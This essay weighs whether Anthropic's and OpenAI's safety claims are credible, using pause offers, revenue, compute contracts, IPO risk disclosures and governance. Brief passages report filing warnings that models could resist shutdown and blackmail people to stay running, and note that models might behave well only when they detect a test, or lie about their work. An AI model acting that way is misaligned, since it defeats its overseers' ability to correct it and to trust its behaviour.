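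Contracts with the companies under review can give evaluators a conflict of interest, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Still, companies in many industries pay their own auditors, and few people outside the developers know how to test AI models. In September, California passed two of Bauer-Kahan's bills on evaluators, one of which creates a public registry. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require evaluators to register, but would let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A company that wanted to prove it welcomed scrutiny could ask the government to assign evaluators and collect the fees.

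### Offers to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier AI development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public in the same fortnight.

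A sincere company may have good reason to attach such a condition, since pausing alone could give away its lead without making anyone safer. But the condition also makes the offer less risky to make. Suppose an indifferent company would lose $50 billion by pausing and gain $2 billion in reputation just by offering to. It would expect to profit from the offer if it thought the chance of everyone accepting was below 4%. Few people in June expected Chinese and American developers to agree soon, so an indifferent company could have made Anthropic's offer with little risk.

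A joint pause might even benefit the company that is ahead, because it would preserve its lead. Its rivals would then have a reason to refuse that is unrelated to safety.

An offer is better evidence when the company also works to make acceptance more likely, for example by helping to build ways to check that everyone has stopped. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Brendan McCord, who opposed the letter, complained that it was too general to show the signers' main disagreement, which was over whether the government should be able to block a model. Amodei's September essay went further because it included one step that Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did, which was to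 admit outside evaluators.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal is more specific than the June ones, so a rival could accept it, reject it or suggest a different measure. Earlier in the year, Brockman's money had supported candidates opposed to stricter rules.

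Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on text prediction would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the limit wouldn't cover. These technical objections are serious, but a competitor that didn't want the limit would be expected to raise them too. If Anthropic proposes a better measure and a level at which it would stop, the objections will look more like an attempt to make an agreement work. Until then, both companies can keep training while they discuss how to measure progress.

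## How does living on revenue change what a company says and does?

Both companies have to pay for that training, and much of the money now comes from people who don't share their founders' fears. A donor may give because a founder is worried about AI, but a business customer wants a model that works, a lender wants to be repaid, and a shareholder hopes the company will grow.

### From donors to shareholders

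OpenAI has spoken to most of these audiences in turn. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and Altman's pitch to Musk stressed safety. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits.

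A year later OpenAI was raising money again, and its pitch was about growth. According to a source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), it told investors that sales had sped up since it launched GPT-6 Astra. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $50 billion, and it expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. This doesn't show that Altman had stopped caring about safety. Investors ask about sales, much as Musk asked about safety, so neither pitch is much evidence of which Altman would protect if the two conflicted.

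Anthropic was a company from the start, but for years it sold very little. The Los Angeles Times reports that its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which implies revenue of about $0.38 billion in 2024. The 2026 figures in the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue ($bn) | Average for two weeks ($bn) |
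|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 0.38 | 0.015 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| January to June 2026 | 16.3 | 1.3 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 2.6 |

Most of this money comes from other businesses. By the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. But two customers, neither of them tied to a long-term contract, supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Customers who bought through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47%, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. Like many grantees, Anthropic depends heavily on a few organisations, though these want sales rather than research.

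Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The shares closed that day at about $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that seven businesses, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. All seven supply AI chips, memory or computing, so they gain both as shareholders and as suppliers if Anthropic expands.

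Other new shareholders are less likely to push for growth. The analytics firm Intropic expects index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in a stock index, so they can't sell Anthropic's shares just because they dislike a decision to delay a model.

### Contracts that assume growth

Pressure from suppliers is easier to measure. By November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Its agreements with SpaceX alone could cost up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's largest customers and owns xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

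Anthropic can't easily get out of these deals. When its commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80% of that was in contracts it could not cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the computing. Of the current total, $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

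The second figure averages about $105 billion a year. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and it also has salaries and other costs. Its savings could cover part of the gap for a time, but the contracts make sense only if the company expects to grow a great deal. Like a public promise about safety, which is meant to constrain a developer, these contracts constrain Anthropic, but they do so in favour of growth, and its suppliers can sue if it doesn't pay.

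The contracts still leave Anthropic free to decide how to use the chips. It manages them as a single pool and assigns them wherever it thinks they will be most productive. If it paused the training of stronger models, it would still be paying for the computing, so a long pause would be expensive. But safety researchers could use the idle chips to do much more research at little extra cost.

### Customers who want control

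Amodei has long argued that customers' interests favour safety. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models people can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Investors also care about control. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised the question of whether AI companies could keep expanding.

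This argument works for failures that customers can see. A bank will stop paying for a model that deletes its records or lies about its work. But it has little reason to pay extra for defences against a stranger who uses the same model to design a virus, because most of the victims would be other people. The bank also can't easily notice when a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. So customers may pay for much of the everyday work on reliability but very little of the work on preventing catastrophes, and a company that invests only in reliability may just be serving its market.

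### What money frees a company from

Revenue also makes a company independent of its earlier funders. In 2017, Musk could threaten to stop funding OpenAI in the middle of an argument over control. Nobody has that power over Anthropic now. It had about $230 billion in cash after the share sale, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), and it has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future.

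Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and promised not to give in to business or political pressure. He has a point about investors, since a company that doesn't need their money is freer to disappoint them. But Anthropic still depends on its suppliers and on customers who could leave for a competitor. He gave up nothing by making the promise that day, so the evidence will have to come from later decisions.

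He also hopes to borrow, and told CNBC that Anthropic would like an investment-grade credit rating, which its bonds narrowly miss, according to thezvi. Lenders get the same repayment however well the company does, so they have less to gain from a risky race than shareholders do, and more reason to fear a disaster that bankrupts the company. But they would also dislike a voluntary pause that made it harder for Anthropic to pay them.

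Commercial success can also give a company's warnings more weight. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei hopes a larger Anthropic will help him influence the rest of the industry. A company with more to lose also takes a larger risk when it warns of danger. If an alarming essay cut the share price by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion, including more than $1 billion for Anthropic's seven founders, who own about a tenth of the company. Amodei published his November essay under those conditions, so it is slightly better evidence of sincerity than the same essay would have been in 2023. The evidence would be stronger if investors were known to dislike such essays.

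### What a two-week delay costs

If Anthropic had sold nothing for two weeks, it would have lost about $0.18 billion in sales at its 2025 rate and about $2.6 billion at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 15 times as much. Delaying one new model by two weeks would lose it less than this during the delay, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. If the delay cost it a tenth of its sales, the loss in 2026 would be about $0.26 billion. Anthropic would save little on computing, since it has to pay for most of it anyway.

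Later losses could take the total above that bound. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 6% every two weeks. If all of that growth came from new models, and a delay set it back by two weeks, each later quarter's revenue would be nearly 6% lower for as long as the growth continued. At the company's current revenue, that is about $1 billion a quarter. Some of the growth probably has other causes, such as customers finding more uses for the models they already have, so the true loss should be lower.

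The increase changes what a company shows by delaying or refusing to delay. A delay can distinguish a sincere company from an indifferent one only if it costs more than the indifferent company would gain and less than the sincere one would. Suppose the upper bounds are the actual costs, a two-week delay earns either company a reputation worth $0.5 billion, and the sincere company also values the added safety at $1 billion. Both companies would delay at a cost of $0.18 billion, but neither would at $2.6 billion, even though the sincere company cares about safety as much as before. If it valued the added safety at $2.5 billion, only it would delay at the higher cost.

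A small company's delay, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back an early Claude model, is weaker evidence that it cares about safety than a rich company's delay can be. But if Anthropic refuses to delay a model now, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't care about safety than it was when the company had little to lose. Anthropic's reputation has probably also become more valuable now that thousands of businesses rely on Claude, so its delays are somewhat less convincing than their costs alone suggest.

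Even the full $2.6 billion, though, is only about 1% of Anthropic's cash. The company could easily afford to delay a model for a few weeks, but it would struggle to afford several years of slow growth. If it refuses a short delay, it must expect to lose ground to rivals or think the delay would do little good.

Some critics think the rising cost of pausing has already changed Anthropic's behaviour. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb argues that the company loosened its commitment to pause step by step, each time at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds in its scaling policy with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The company was worth around $20 billion at some point in 2024 and $965 billion by May 2026.

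The timing fits almost any explanation. Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that nearly everything it did later happened at a higher one, while its models became more capable and its competition fiercer. Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause, and both belong to businesses that already made large profits from advertising. They did not need revenue from AI to survive, which suggests that competition was the main cause.

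### Why a prospectus lists every danger

Anthropic's S-1 was the first long document in which the company warned prospective shareholders about the danger of AI. The State of AI, a news site, argues that the filing differs from Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. For the previous five years, according to the site, talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and was good for its brand.

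Liability for a prospectus mostly encourages companies to warn of risks. Investors can sue for their losses under the Securities Act of 1933 if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or leaves out something they needed to know, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document carefully, but the company can't. Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion, so an omission could be ruinous, while adding a page of warnings takes a lawyer a few hours.

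Lists of risks also protect a company's forecasts. Courts are less willing to let investors sue over a failed prediction if the same document warned them specifically about what might go wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, tries to discourage padding by requiring a short summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages and telling companies to put generic risks at the end. Anthropic's risk section is 93 pages long, which suggests that the summary requirement does little to discourage length.

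A company indifferent to risk but with the same lawyers would have included most of the warnings in Anthropic's filing, at similar length. Risk takes up about 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of SpaceX's. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic is twice as worried, because the two companies have different businesses and lawyers, and Anthropic had more to explain about an untested form of control.

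The wording is more useful, especially where a company admits something that its rivals would rather leave out. But even specific wording may not be the company's own idea, because SEC staff read draft filings in private and can ask a company to expand its discussion of a risk, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. Anthropic added text on AI safety in its amendment of 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That text would be better evidence of Anthropic's own priorities if the SEC didn't ask for it, and outsiders should be able to find out, since the SEC normally publishes its letters some weeks after it finishes a review.

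### Does the filing play danger down?

thezvi thinks it does. He complains, among other things, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice.

Anthropic's wording, as Boston 25 News reports it, supports him. Anthropic says that the danger would be greatest if AI systems were "misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to act largely on their own. The sentence is about AI systems in general, and its passive verbs leave out who would misuse or weaponize them. Yet Anthropic itself sells models that work with considerable autonomy. Anthropic also gives no probability or date for the danger, although Hubinger had publicly given both. Amodei had warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

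Other parts of the filing are blunter. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and might blackmail people to stay in operation. It said that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or repair, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test them properly. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Few technology companies would volunteer that last admission, and shareholders can act on it, since they would bear much of the uninsured loss.

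Anthropic usually describes these dangers as threats to its business. For instance, if its safeguards fall behind, it could face more accidents, new regulation and harm to its reputation. Risk sections exist to inform shareholders, which explains this focus, though it sounds callous when the subject is extinction. Extinction is also an odd thing to warn investors about, since no one would be alive to sue. thezvi similarly jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

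Anthropic's warnings to investors about competition reveal more about its priorities. It warned that its models might fall behind if it couldn't get enough computing power or used it badly. In thezvi's reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is thus telling investors that fast progress could outpace its safeguards, but also that the company could fail if progress is too slow. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. That matches what Amodei wrote in September, so on this point at least, the company told investors and the public the same thing.

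Anthropic was vaguer about spending on safety. It said that "frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment", which describes a duty of the whole industry and doesn't commit Anthropic to any amount. It did promise $200 million for work with governments on AI's economic effects, but that is about what it earns in a day. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic also told investors that in its culture, AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", which an investor could take to mean that safety will never cost much.

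According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of the public good, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term. It added that its decisions might conflict even with its long-term financial interests. These direct statements that safety could cost money count against thezvi's claim that the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. But they are broad enough to cover anything from a week's delay to the loss of the company's lead, and a lawyer would have wanted them anyway, because they make it harder for a disappointed shareholder to complain later.

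thezvi is right that the filing is milder than what Anthropic's leaders and researchers say elsewhere. That is weak evidence of insincerity, because cautious lawyers following the conventions of risk sections would write much the same text. An investor who read only the filing would know that Anthropic's products are dangerous, but probably not that some of its senior staff think those products might kill them.

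### Who can put safety above profit?

A company that wants to give up profit for safety needs somebody with the power to do it. Anthropic has divided that power among its directors, founders, trustees and employees.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these duties on the cover. This legal status protects directors who choose safety, because shareholders will find it hard to sue them for neglecting profit. It doesn't oblige directors to choose safety. Customers and the public can't sue to enforce the balance, but shareholders in a listed company can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Safety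 campaigners could probably raise $2 million, but to win they would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or hadn't informed themselves.

The founders have more practical power. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through their own shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if they all agree, they control over 60% and public shareholders can't outvote them. Four founders could therefore commit the company's largest bloc of votes to an expensive decision in favour of safety.

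The founders could equally commit the company to a race, because their voting control protects their priorities from investors, whatever those priorities are. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, only 1.4% of their holding, and kept a stake worth nearly $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, so much of any loss from a delay would fall on causes they support. That weakens the selfish motive for growth, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a higher share price.

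The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, is supposed to check them. Its trustees can't dismiss Amodei, but the directors they choose could. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees' votes on such matters depend mostly on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most votes have given up the most private gain.

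*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this arrangement weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The last charge is harder to sustain since the listing, at least on paper, because many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting stock and the founders can outvote everyone else. The trust's independence from the founders is more doubtful. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee made a career in AI safety. Vas Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official.

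Nobody outside Anthropic has seen these bodies disagree over a costly safety decision, and some people doubt the bodies would stand up to the founders. Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and an open letter that week called its plans a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

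On paper, OpenAI's rules are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, those directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety or security questions, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance safety against shareholders' financial interests. But OpenAI's directors have a large say in what counts as a safety question. When the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation's wealth is mainly OpenAI stock, so a decision that slowed the company down would leave the foundation with less to give away.

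Formal control of a company can mean little in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but it took him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many employees held stakes whose value depended on the company's survival.
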